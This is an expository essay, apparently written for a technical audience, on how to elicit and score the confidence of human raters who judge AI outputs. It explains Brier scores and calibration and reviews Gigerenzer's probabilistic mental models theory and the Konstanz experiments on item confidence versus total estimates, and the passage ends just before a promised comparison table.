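# Eliciting calibrated confidence from human raters who judge AI outputs one at a time

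## What raters are asked and how their confidence is scored

Developers of AI systems pay people, known as raters or annotators, to judge the systems' outputs one at a time. A rater might decide that an answer is correct, that a claim has no support, or that the second of two replies is better. Some of those who collect these judgments also ask how sure the rater is of each one. The rater's stated confidence is useful only to the extent that it matches how often the rater is right. Psychologists have asked people to put numbers on their confidence for decades, and they have found that this match depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

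In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people fact-checked single sentences from answers written by Gemini, Google's AI model. The raters could search the web. For each sentence they chose one of five labels, such as "Accurate" or "Unsupported", or chose "Can't confidently assess". The study used up to 28 verdicts from each person, and on average the raters were right 75.1% of the time. Suppose one of them had also given a percentage confidence after every sentence, and at the end had estimated how many of their 28 verdicts were right. The percentages might average 85% while the final estimate is 20, or 71%, and these can't both be right because they describe the same verdicts. Gaps in this direction are common in psychologists' experiments and are called the confidence-frequency effect.

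Raters can plausibly give a percentage for each sentence. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that they knew was usually but not always right. The participants gave a probability for each possible answer before and after talking to the model, and also rated their own confidence.

### Why an overseer wants the number

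The overseer, who acts on the raters' verdicts, may want to know their confidence to decide which verdicts to check again. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which concerns the documents that set out how a clinical trial will run, two experts reviewed the 40 items on which a language model had the lowest confidence and upheld the original decision on 35. They also reviewed 24 items drawn at random from the rest and upheld all of them. Jain and colleagues also used a language model's confidence, sending people only the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which an AI fact-checker was least sure. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority verdict of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7%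 to 89.3%. A human rater's confidence could guide review in the same way, provided that the verdicts given with low confidence are in fact less reliable.

An overseer can also use confidence to weight labels when merging the verdicts of several raters or training another model on them. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which merged labels were more accurate when they took annotators' confidence into account, but adds that unskilled annotators tend to overrate themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), on training AI models from human preferences, also proposes weights, but bases them on how consistently an annotator answers, which an overseer can measure without relying on self-reports.

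An overseer without an answer key may also use confidence to estimate the error rate, reading a mean of 85% as a sign that about 15% of the verdicts are wrong. This estimate is accurate only if mean confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct. Other uses depend less on this match. Sorting verdicts for review, for example, only requires confidence to rank them in the right order, so the right ones would still be reviewed if all of a rater's figures were ten points too high.

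### Four questions

*Item confidence* is the probability a rater gives that one verdict is right. A *total estimate* is the rater's estimate of how many verdicts in a batch were right. A *category estimate* is the share of verdicts the rater expects to be right among those they gave the same confidence, such as 90%.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, put all three questions to the same 80 students. The students answered 350 two-choice questions, most of them about which of two German cities had more inhabitants. After each answer, they marked their confidence on a printed scale. After every 50 answers, they estimated how many of the 50 they had got right. At the end, they received an enlarged copy of the scale and estimated what proportion of their answers at each step was correct. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked for this category estimate because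 they doubted that people treat 90% confidence in an answer as the same thing as expecting nine in ten such answers to be right.

A *group estimate* is an estimate of how often something is true among many cases that share a description. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, showed students a short personality profile, such as extrovert, intuitive and decisive. Half of the students predicted many things about one person with that profile, such as whether the person enjoyed gambling, and gave their confidence in each prediction. The other half predicted what most people with the profile had answered, and estimated the percentage who had given that answer. Someone checking an AI's work would instead estimate how many of 100 answers like this one are correct. Like the total estimate, this is a frequency, but it concerns the AI's answers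 rather than the rater's own judgments. A rater may believe that only 60 in 100 such answers are correct and still be nearly certain of having sorted the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

When a rater chooses between two verdicts, item confidence usually runs from 50% to 100%. The scale starts at 50% because a rater who thinks "correct" has only a 40% chance of being right should choose "incorrect", which has a 60% chance. Gigerenzer and colleagues used seven steps (50%, 51–60%, 61–70% and so on up to 91–99%, then 100%) and told the students to mark 50% if they had only guessed and 100% if they were absolutely certain. The minimum is lower when there are more than two verdicts. With five labels, a rater can sensibly choose the most likely one at 30% confidence.

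Many forms don't ask for confidence as a percentage. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), annotators judged which of two stories was closer to a third and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When an AI judge was most confident, it agreed in 94.6% of cases with annotators who had answered 4, in 97.0% with those who had answered 5, and less often with unsure annotators. The ratings are therefore informative, but we can't tell whether a 4 was too high, because it doesn't stand for any particular chance of being right.

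### Scoring the answers

Scoring takes checked items, meaning items whose right verdict the overseer already knows. For verdict number *i*, let pᵢ be the rater's confidence, written as a number between 0 and 1, and let xᵢ be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. With N verdicts,

overconfidence score = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ xᵢ

which is mean confidence minus the proportion right. A negative score means underconfidence.

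*Calibration* is agreement between a rater's confidence and the proportion of verdicts that are right at each level of confidence. A rater can be poorly calibrated and still have an overconfidence score of zero. For example, a rater who is right on 7 of 10 verdicts given at 90% confidence, and on 8 of 10 given at 60%, has a mean confidence of 75% and is right 75% of the time. The score is zero because the rater's confidence is 20 points too high at one level and 20 points too low at the other.

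*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, whatever its average level. One of the five raters in *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026), a study of explanations for errors in computer vision, gave every item medium confidence. That rater's confidence had no discrimination, even if medium fairly described their accuracy. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists this measure, along with calibration and the Brier score, for checking automated scanners that report a confidence.

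The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, takes in both properties:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and a rater who always answers 50% scores 0.25 regardless of how many judgments are right. Squaring the error makes honest reporting the best strategy. If a rater believes the chance of being right is q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

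If a rater gives 10 verdicts at 90% confidence and gets 7 right, then gives 10 at 60% and gets 6 right, mean confidence is 75% and accuracy is 65% (13 out of 20), so the overconfidence score is 10 points. At 90%, each right verdict adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The sum is 4.90, and dividing it by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout. If the overseer replaces every 90% with 70%, the score improves to 0.225.

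Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, reviews ways of splitting the Brier score into parts. In the version most used in psychology, which comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, nₖ is the number of verdicts at confidence level k, cₖ is that confidence, aₖ is the proportion right at that level and a is the proportion right overall:

Brier score = a(1 − a) + (1/N) Σ nₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(aₖ − a)²

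The middle term measures the failure of calibration and the last one, which lowers the score, measures discrimination. For the 20 verdicts the terms are 0.2275, 0.0200 and 0.0025. Changing 90% to 70% removes the 0.0200 and leaves the rest alone. What remains is a rater whose sense of which verdicts are safe is worth almost nothing, and no adjustment of the numbers will repair that. Other ways of reporting confidence in the same 20 verdicts make the point clearer:

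| Confidence reported | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten, 60% on ten | 75% | 10 points | 0.245 |
| 70% on ten, 60% on ten | 65% | 0 | 0.225 |
| 75% on all | 75% | 10 points | 0.2375 |
| 100% on the 13 right, 50% on the 7 wrong | 82.5% | 17.5 points | 0.0875 |

The rater in the bottom row is by far the most useful, because rechecking the seven verdicts marked 50% would catch every mistake. This rater also has the worst overconfidence score, so an overseer who ranked raters by that score alone would put this one last.

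A total estimate of 13 would be exactly right for all four rows. The overseer could use it to calculate the error rate, 7 in 20, but not to find the seven errors.

Twenty verdicts are very few to base such figures on. A rater with a true success rate of 90% will still get 7 or fewer out of 10 right about 7% of the time. Brier scores from different batches are also not directly comparable. Yates imagines two diagnosticians who score 0.13 and 0.23, the first with patients of whom 10% have the disease and the second with patients of whom 45% do. Subtracting a(1 − a), where a is the proportion of patients with the disease, shows that the second is more skilled. Yates treats that term as outside the diagnosticians' control. This is only partly true for raters, because their proportion of right verdicts depends on both the difficulty of the items and their own skill.

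### What counts as right

All these scores require a set of correct answers, and even in fact-checking, people decide what those answers are. Jain and colleagues counted a verdict as right if it matched a label from more careful human raters. They counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong, so a rater who sensibly declined to judge scored the same as one who judged wrongly.

Quality grades make a less reliable answer key for scoring confidence, because annotators disagree about them. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test built from long AI-written research reports, three PhD annotators ranked the reports separately. Their agreement was 63% at first and about 85% after discussion, and the researchers discarded the cases that stayed in dispute. This makes the key more reliable, but it removes the items on which a sensible rater would have been unsure, so calibration measured on the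 rest may not carry over to ordinary work. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, kept its disputed cases and used the majority view of five annotators, who were unanimous on 68 of 100. When the researchers compared an automated judge with the majority, eight of its nine false alarms were on cases that one or two annotators had also flagged, so it is hard to call all eight plain errors.

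In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate tasks in which every item has one true label from tasks in which the true label may differ from person to person, as it may with hate speech, so that two raters can disagree and both be right. When an item has only one true label, disagreement is error, which they attribute to difficult items, lasting habits of the annotator and temporary causes such as fatigue.

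*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target for a preference between two AI replies as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a stated population would prefer reply B. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) likewise treats a single annotator's label as one random draw from the population. Suppose 80% of an expert panel prefer B, and a rater chooses B with 80% confidence. That confidence is right if the standard is a panel member picked at random, but too low if the standard is the panel's majority, which certainly prefers B. If the rater meant "I am 80% sure that I like B better", no panel can confirm or refute it. Confidence in a preference or grade can therefore be calibrated only against a stated standard, which the rater has to know before giving a number.

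### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers used "overconfidence" to mean three different things. *Overestimation* is overrating one's own performance, as when a rater who got 13 of 20 verdicts right believes that 15 were right. *Overplacement* is wrongly believing that one is better than others. *Overprecision* is being too sure that a belief is accurate. For example, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain quantities such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half of the ranges contain the true value.

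The same person can be overconfident in one of these three ways and underconfident in the other two. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, describe a student who is sure of having scored below 60% and come last, but who scored 75%, about the class average. The student underestimated both their score and their standing in the class, but was still far too certain. To measure such combinations, they asked people for the probability of every possible score from 0 to 10 on a ten-item task, once for themselves and once for another participant chosen at random.

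When raters choose between two verdicts, their confidence in a single item can't distinguish overestimating their performance from being too sure of their knowledge. Moore and Healy point out that the two errors are the same in this case, because a rater who is too sure that a verdict is right makes both. A rater also can't be too sure of having got an item wrong, because a rater who believed that would switch to the other verdict. Questions about a whole batch can separate the two errors. For example, a rater who estimates that 11 of 20 verdicts were right, and is certain that no more than 12 were, when in fact 13 were, has underestimated their performance and been too sure of their estimate.

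## First view: confidence is sound, but the questions are unrepresentative

The rater imagined earlier gave percentages that averaged 85% but thought that 71% of the verdicts were right. Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that such a person may be judging sensibly both times. On their account, people draw on one body of experience to judge a single answer and on another to judge a batch, and each judgment is accurate when the questions resemble the experience behind it. In their view, confidence in single answers was too high in earlier experiments because psychologists had picked questions that were unusually likely to mislead people.

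They called this the theory of probabilistic mental models. It concerns quick, spontaneous judgments of confidence, and their main example is the questions about the sizes of German cities.

### How a person arrives at a number

The person first looks for a direct answer in memory. Asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants, someone may recall that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 and Bonn has more than 290,000. The ranges don't overlap, so the person answers "Bonn" with 100% confidence. A person can also answer by elimination. Someone asked whether the letter P on a car stands for Poland or Portugal can answer "Portugal" if they remember that Polish cars carry PL. Memory sometimes fails, so even on this theory some answers given with certainty are wrong.

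Direct solutions are uncommon. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate that people settle only about 19% of general-knowledge questions this way. For the rest they have to infer the answer, and they begin with a *reference class*, a set of cases known from experience that includes the two in question. For Heidelberg and Bonn it might be all cities in Germany. Within that class, certain facts go along with size. Large cities are more likely than small ones to have a football team in the Bundesliga, the top German league, or to be the capital of a state. Facts of this kind are *cues*. For two cities a and b from a reference class R,

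cue validity = p(a is larger | a has the feature and b does not; R)

Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated the true validity of the football cue for West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using the 1988/89 season. In 91% of the pairs where only one city had a Bundesliga team, that city was the larger one. They assume that the validity people learn is close to the true one, at least on average across a group. They call this assumption bold, but they point to research suggesting that people keep track of how often things happen with little effort or attention.

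The person tries the cues from most to least valid. A cue is usable only if the person thinks that one city has the feature and the other lacks it, which covers two of the nine possible combinations of "yes", "no" and "no idea". Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a Bundesliga team, so the football cue doesn't help. Neither was a state capital, and their licence-plate codes are equally long. The person may eventually recall that Bonn was the capital of West Germany. This cue is usable only in pairs that include Bonn, and its validity isn't especially high, because Bonn was small for a capital. The person still stops there, answers "Bonn" and reports the validity of that cue as their confidence. Someone who finds no usable cue guesses and reports 50%.

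A person who stops at the first usable cue can still be well calibrated, as long as they have learned that cue's validity correctly. Gigerenzer and colleagues think people are likely to stop there when there are many questions and few cues apply to each. They mention an experiment in which people had to write down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and produced only about three on average. They left open when people would do better by combining cues.

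### Why the choice of questions matters

Suppose a test consists of 100 pairs drawn at random from all the city pairs to which the football cue applies. A person who has learned the cue's validity will choose the city with the team every time and report 91% confidence. About 91 of the answers will be right, so the overconfidence score will be close to zero, even though this person knows no population figures and gets about nine questions wrong.

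Now suppose the tester adds exceptions, so that the city with the team is larger in only 70 of the 100 pairs. The person taking the test can't tell, so their confidence stays at 91% while their accuracy falls to 70%, which gives an overconfidence score of 21 points. If the tester had instead removed every exception, the same person would have been right every time at 91% confidence, and therefore underconfident. A fair test therefore has to include misleading questions in the same proportion as they occur in the world.

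Most tests involve several cues. If wⱼ is the share of answers that depend on cue j, vⱼ the validity the person has learned for it, and sⱼ the proportion of those answers that are right in this particular test, then

overconfidence score = Σ wⱼ(vⱼ − sⱼ)

with guesses counted as a cue whose validity is 0.5. Drawing questions at random keeps each sⱼ close to vⱼ, provided that the person has learned the validities correctly. It also follows that a test can be hard without making anyone overconfident. When few cues apply, people mostly guess, and their confidence and accuracy fall towards 50% together. Overconfidence arises when cues that usually work fail more often than usual.

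Tests of general knowledge are likely to contain questions of that sort. "Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?" is a good test question because almost everyone gets it wrong, while the same question about Berlin and Rome would be too easy to include. In 1991 Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of no study of confidence in general knowledge that had defined a population of questions and drawn from it at random. A set drawn this way is a *representative set*, and any other is a *selected set*.

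The concern with sampling comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who complained in the 1940s that experimenters carefully chose the people they studied but not the situations they put them in. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe his alternative in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* An experimenter stopped a student at random moments of her day and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she had just noticed, such as a window across the campus. Her answers showed how well she judged size in ordinary life, which a set of visual illusions could not have shown. Gigerenzer and colleagues suspect that visual illusions would produce the most extreme overconfidence, even though eyesight is generally reliable.

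### Why the total comes out lower

Gigerenzer (1991) explains in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that people estimating how many of their last 50 answers were right need a different reference class (similar tests they took in the past) and different cues, such as their scores on those tests. Knowing about football teams doesn't help with this estimate. Someone who usually gets a little over half of such questions right can estimate 27 out of 50, however sure they felt about each answer.

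Gigerenzer and colleagues illustrate the difference with two friends, K and O, both expert wine tasters. K gives O a bottle from his cellar on condition that O guesses where the grapes grew. O knows how wines from Portugal and South Africa usually taste, so he can be fairly sure of each guess. He also knows that K sometimes picks an untypical bottle to test him, so over many bottles he expects to be right less often than his confidence in each guess suggests.

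A perfectly consistent taster would take this into account and lower his confidence in every guess. According to the theory, O doesn't, because tasting a wine brings to mind only what he knows about wines, and his past success rate is a fact about K's game. In this theory, people have accurate knowledge of both kinds but don't combine it.

K then switches to a random selection of French red wines and asks O which region each comes from, without telling him that the tricks have stopped. O's average confidence now matches his success rate. But he still expects an occasional trick, so he underestimates how many he will get right.

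Gigerenzer and colleagues also deny that a mismatch between confidence and the proportion right breaks any rule of probability. Frequentists such as the mathematician Richard von Mises define a probability as a long-run frequency within a defined class, so a single answer doesn't have one. Bruno de Finetti took probabilities to be degrees of belief, which no experience could prove right or wrong. Even if these arguments show that people with such mismatches aren't irrational, an overseer still needs to know how many of the verdicts given at 90% are mistaken. That is a question about frequency, so the overseer can fairly judge the raters' numbers against the proportion right.

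### Five predictions

Imagine a person whose cues have an average validity of 75%, and who has usually scored about 55% on tests of general knowledge. With these invented figures, the theory gives the following results for an ordinary test and for a random sample of questions from a familiar field:

| Questions | Proportion right | Mean item confidence | Total estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, as in an ordinary test | 55% | 75% | 55% |
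| Drawn at random | 75% | 75% | 55% |

The first row shows the first prediction, that people taking an ordinary test will be overconfident about single answers but accurate about their total. The second row shows the second prediction, that on randomly drawn questions their confidence in single answers will be accurate but their estimate of the total will be too low. The person's confidence and estimated total are the same in both rows, and only the proportion of correct answers changes.

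Gigerenzer and colleagues expected item confidence to exceed the total estimate even if people had learned the wrong validities for their cues. That seems too strong, because someone who thought their cues were much weaker than they are could report item confidence as low as their total estimate.

The third prediction is about category estimates, in which people say what proportion of their "90%" answers were right. This is a judgment of frequency, so people should draw on their experience of past tests. Gigerenzer and colleagues expected these estimates to be about right for selected sets of questions and too low for representative ones. A person could therefore say "90%" after each of 20 answers and later estimate that only 16 were right.

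The other two predictions concern the *hard-easy effect*, the finding that overconfidence scores are higher on hard sets of questions and are zero or negative on easy ones. One explanation was that people hardly notice how difficult questions are. If Gigerenzer and colleagues are right, the effect depends on how the experimenter chose the two sets. Their fourth prediction is that the effect will vanish when both sets are representative or equally unrepresentative. Their fifth is that it will reverse, with people more overconfident on the easier questions, when the harder set is representative and the easier one is selected for difficulty.

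Gigerenzer and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in results that Ronis and Yates had published in 1987. People had answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the outcomes of basketball games. They got more of the general-knowledge questions right but were more overconfident about them. The predictions were harder, but the games could not have been selected for surprising outcomes because they had not been played yet. The theory explains this pattern well, but the results already existed when Gigerenzer and colleagues applied it to them, so they are weaker support than a new experiment would be.

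*Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) reports two attempts to test the fourth prediction. Hoffrage, one of the theory's authors, first asked German students to pick the larger city in pairs of randomly drawn German cities and pairs of randomly drawn American ones. He expected the American pairs to be much harder, but the students got 75.7% of the German pairs and 76.0% of the American pairs right, so he had no hard set. This was probably because they had never heard of some of the American cities and correctly took those to be the smaller ones.

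For the second attempt he drew pairs from a list of 286 famous people. Students correctly judged which of the two had lived longer 57.1% of the time and which was born earlier 73.5% of the time. Their overconfidence scores were 5.2 and 3.3 points, respectively. The theory predicts no difference, but 1.9 points is very little for two sets so far apart in difficulty. This result helps answer critics who had objected that people seemed well calibrated on representative sets only because those sets were easy. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, also found a difference between selected and representative sets that difficulty could not explain.

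### Which reference class?

Gigerenzer and colleagues admitted that they could not say in general which reference class a person will use. Later work by Hoffrage showed that the answer isn't clear even for city questions, where they had thought it fairly clear. Hoffrage and Hertwig report that the validity of the football cue is 90% among the 65 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, 81% among those with more than 200,000, and only 65% among the 16 with more than 300,000.

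A small example shows how this can happen. Let A to F be six cities in order of size, with A the largest, and suppose that only A and C have a team. The cue applies to eight pairs and gives the right answer in seven, because A is larger than B, D, E and F, and C is larger than D, E and F. It fails only for C and B. If the class contains only the three largest cities, the cue applies to two pairs, A with B and C with B, and is right only for the first. The cue looked so reliable among all six cities because of the comparisons with small cities.

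Random sampling is therefore not enough to make confidence accurate. Hoffrage and Hertwig conclude that the questions must come from the class in which the person learned the cues, but they say they don't know how an experimenter can identify that class.

Hoffrage found that overconfidence can depend on which set of questions is sampled. He asked Austrian students to compare American cities. One group saw pairs drawn at random from all cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and answered 72.3% correctly with a mean confidence of 70.7%. For another group, the pairs came from cities with more than 400,000 inhabitants. Accuracy fell to 61.5% while confidence rose to 73.6%, so this group was overconfident by about 12 points even though its questions were also drawn at random. Hoffrage suggests that the students knew more about the larger cities and wrongly expected this to make their answers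 more accurate.

Each of these groups had only ten students, but he found the same pattern in four other groups for whom he controlled how often recognising a city's name would help. He calls the result a challenge to the theory. A defender could reply that the students had learned their cues on a wider range of cities. But unless someone can identify that range in advance, a defender could use the same reply to explain away any failure.

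### What this would mean for a rater

Whether a person's total estimate or item confidence is more accurate depends on how the questions were chosen and on what the person is used to, so an overseer won't always do better by asking for totals. Gigerenzer and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that frequency estimates are better in general. Like item confidence, a total estimate can go wrong when the questions are unlike those the person has learned from. In the second row of the table above, item confidence is exactly right and the total estimate is 20 points too low.

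Gigerenzer and colleagues also expected the gap between item confidence and the total estimate to shrink in very short batches. Someone who has just answered two questions can easily remember how sure they were of each and use that to estimate how many they got right.

This hypothetical example, with invented numbers, applies the theory to a rater. Suppose the rater has checked thousands of ordinary AI answers and learned some cues. Fluent answers are usually correct, answers with citations are correct more often, and answers that the system repeats when asked again are correct 90% of the time. When the rater sees a repeated answer, they mark it "correct" and report 90% confidence, which is well calibrated in ordinary work.

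The developer then sends the rater only hard cases, as Jain and colleagues did in their fact-checking study. A system can repeat its mistakes, and in this queue the repeated answers are correct only 65% of the time. The cue looks the same, so the rater still marks them "correct" with 90% confidence, which is now 25 points too high.

For a batch of such answers, the accuracy of the total estimate would depend on the rater's history. A rater who has worked on hard queues before and seen the results might correctly estimate that 65% of the verdicts were right. One who has just come from ordinary work would expect the usual success rate and estimate about 90%. This second rater's item confidence and total estimate would both be about 25 points too high, so an overseer would be wrong to take the agreement between them as a good sign. If the experienced rater went back to ordinary answers without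 being told, item confidence would be accurate again, but the total estimate would be too low.

Raters also need to have learned from past results. Students have had years of marked tests, but the theory gives no reason to expect accurate totals from a rater who never finds out which verdicts were wrong.

The theory applies best to raters who judge quickly from how an answer looks. Gigerenzer and colleagues excluded lengthy reflection from their theory, so it doesn't cover a rater who spends ten minutes searching the web. If the search finds the fact, the rater no longer needs cues like fluency, and their reported confidence will depend mainly on how far they trust the source.

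## The experiments that found accurate totals beside overconfident answers

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested their first three predictions in two experiments at the University of Konstanz. Every student answered both a selected and a representative set of questions, so the researchers could compare each student's confidence and total estimates across the two sets.

### The first experiment

To make the representative set, the researchers randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about every possible pair, which came to 300 questions. The selected set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first and whether the zip dates from before or after 1920. Half of the 80 students began with the cities and half with general knowledge. Each student estimated their total of correct answers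 seven times, without being told how they were doing.

On the selected questions, mean confidence was 66.7% and the students were right 52.9% of the time, an overconfidence score of 13.8 points. Even the answers they marked as 100% certain were right only 72.4% of the time. Their estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly were much more accurate, on average about one too low out of 50.

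On the city questions, students' mean confidence in single answers was 70.8% and their accuracy was 71.7%, but they underestimated their total number of correct answers by about nine in 50. One student got 40, 38, 40, 36, 35 and 32 right in the six batches and estimated 28, 30, 23, 25, 23 and 23. Of the 80 students, 71 underestimated their scores, and the average error stayed much the same from the first batch to the last. Half of the students had been warned about overconfidence and half had been promised a prize for the best performance, but neither the warning nor the prize made them less confident.

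The two sets differed in subject as well as in how the researchers had chosen them. To check whether the subject mattered, Gigerenzer and colleagues chose 50 city questions that were as difficult as the 50 general-knowledge ones. The students were about as overconfident on these as on general knowledge, so the subject made little difference. However, the check can't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because choosing city questions that many students got wrong changes both.

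### The second experiment

A sceptic could attribute the gap between confidence and totals to the scales. Students could only report confidence in each item from 50% to 100%, while they could give any total from 0 to 50. Students who suspected trick questions might have wanted to report 40% for some answers but couldn't. That would have raised their item confidence without affecting their totals.

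Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore recruited 97 new students and gave 47 of them a confidence scale that ran from 0% to 100%. If these students came to prefer the other answer after choosing, they were to keep their choice and mark a figure below 50%. They rarely did. Of the 47, 22 never used the lower half of the scale and 16 used it only once or twice. One student used it 67 times, but among the others, figures below 50% made up 0.6% of answers. Overconfidence on the selected questions was 14.4 points with the full scale and 16.4 with the half scale. On the cities, it was 3.7 points with the full scale and 1.8 with the half scale. If the half scale had caused the gap, the full scale should have lowered confidence sharply on both sets.

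The researchers also told all 97 students, in writing and aloud, that X% of the answers to which they gave X% confidence should be right, but the gap still appeared. On the same selected questions, mean confidence was 71.6% and accuracy was 56.2%, while the students who gave a total after every 50 answers estimated that 52.0% were right. On a new random sample of cities, mean confidence was 78.1%, accuracy was 75.3% and the average estimate was 63.5%. Confidence was higher than the average estimate for 82 of the 97 students on the selected set and for 83 on the cities.

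Some overconfidence on the cities remained this time. Sixty students were overconfident and 37 underconfident, and the full-scale group's overconfidence of 3.7 points is three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gigerenzer and colleagues write in their results that overconfidence "largely disappeared", which is more accurate than their later statement, in the discussion, that it was eliminated.

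The gap might also arise because people who feel equally sure in both cases write down higher figures when asked for a percentage than when asked for a count. If so, the gap should be the same size however many answers the count covers. To test this, the researchers had different groups of students estimate a total after every 50, 10, 5 or 2 answers. With batches of 50, confidence in individual answers exceeded the estimates by 18.9 points on the selected set and 15.7 on the cities. With batches of two, the differences were only 6.9 and 3.3 points. Neither confidence nor accuracy differed reliably between the groups, so the change came from the estimates.

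The theory predicted this. The estimates for two answers are crude, though, because a student who is 75% sure of each answer expects 1.5 to be right but has to say 1 or 2. The exact size of the remaining gap therefore doesn't mean much, but the gap shrank enough to suggest that a rater who gives a total after every two verdicts will mostly be repeating their confidence in the individual verdicts.

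### Certain of each answer, but not of all of them

These are the average category estimates from the end of the first experiment:

| Confidence marked | Number of answers | Estimated right | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,166 | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| 91–99% | 1,629 | 82.7% | 81.6% |
| 81–90% | 2,534 | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| 71–80% | 2,950 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| 61–70% | 3,506 | 57.3% | 65.6% |
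| 51–60% | 4,036 | 53.7% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 8,178 | 49.8% | 56.3% |

Students expected only about 83% of the answers they had marked 91–99% to be right, which was very nearly correct. They expected 93% of the answers they had marked 100% to be right. The average student marked 100% about 65 times and was wrong about seven times. The 93% estimate allows for four or five mistakes, so it removed more than half of the error in the original figures.

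Students answered the same question at the end of the second experiment, and 67 of the 97 estimated that fewer than 100% of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were right. In interviews afterwards, the researchers pointed out that these students must have believed they had broken the instruction to match their confidence to the proportion right. Most replied that they really had been 100% confident each time. They knew some of those answers would be wrong but not which ones, so they couldn't tell which confidence figures to lower.

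A person can correct their confidence figures without knowing which answers are wrong. Someone who expects to be wrong on seven of every 100 answers they feel certain of could mark all of them 93%. The students had the information they needed to do this but didn't use it. When asked how they had arrived at their confidence, most gave reasons about the cities, such as that a city was in the industrial Ruhr region, where most cities are large. Gigerenzer and colleagues found no sign in the interviews that anyone had considered how often they were right. This fits the researchers' theory, although people can't always report accurately on how they reached a judgment.

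The category estimates are weaker evidence for the third prediction, because it differs for selected and representative questions and the students gave a single set of estimates for both. Six in seven questions were about cities. On the selected questions alone, answers marked 100% were right 72.4% of the time and those marked 91–99% were right 66.3% of the time. If the students would have given the same estimates for those questions, the estimates were about 21 and 16 points too high. A rater's category estimates might therefore look accurate over a month of mixed work but be far too high for the difficult part of it.

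The two kinds of frequency estimate also differ. Over all 350 questions, the students were right 69% of the time and their mean confidence was about 70%. Their category estimates, weighted by the number of answers in each category, give an expected accuracy of 65%, but their estimates of their total correct answers average only about 53%. Gigerenzer and colleagues acknowledge that the category estimates were higher than they had expected. The students could see the confidence scale while making those estimates, which may have pulled their figures towards the printed percentages.

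They may also have left lucky guesses out of their totals. They marked 50% on 29% of the questions, and their category estimates show that they expected about half of those guesses to be right. Someone who counted only the answers they thought they knew would get a total 14 or 15 points too low. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it would account for the 12-point gap between the two estimates.

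### How accurate the totals were

On the selected questions, the students' average estimate of their total differed from their average score by one answer in 50. This is the best-known evidence that people judge their totals well, but individual estimates were less accurate than the average suggests. Forty-four students estimated too low, 35 too high and one exactly right, so errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

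The averages also give reason for doubt. In the first experiment, the students got about 26 of the 50 selected questions right and estimated 25. In each batch of 50 city questions, they got about 36 right and estimated 27. Their scores differed by more than nine answers between the two sets, but their estimates differed by little more than one. A student who wrote "26" after every batch, without reading the questions, would have seemed just as accurate on the selected set.

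Twenty-five out of 50 is also the score a person would expect from guessing every answer, and "about half" is a natural reply from anyone with no clear idea of how they did. The selected set was so hard that this reply happened to be nearly correct.

If the theory is right, it makes sense for the estimates to stay the same, because people base them on their scores in past tests. The estimates would then be accurate on the selected set because it resembled those tests, not purely by luck. But the students would still have been reporting what they usually score, with little sense of how they had done on this set.

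In the second experiment, the students' estimates moved more, from 26 out of 50 on the selected questions to about 32 on the city questions, while their scores rose from 28 to about 38. They noticed much of the difference between the sets. A fixed expectation from past tests can't explain that by itself, but Gigerenzer and colleagues allow that people may also use their average confidence in a batch to estimate the total.

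May, a psychologist, reported the same kind of gap in 1987, and Brenner and colleagues believe she was the first to do so. Her students answered questions about psychology with a mean confidence of 81%, got 72% right and estimated that they had got 63% right. Their confidence was therefore 9 percentage points too high, and their estimated total was 9 points too low. The next table compares her figures with those from Konstanz. The totals for the first experiment come from the average errors, and those for the second come only from students who gave a total after every 50 answers.

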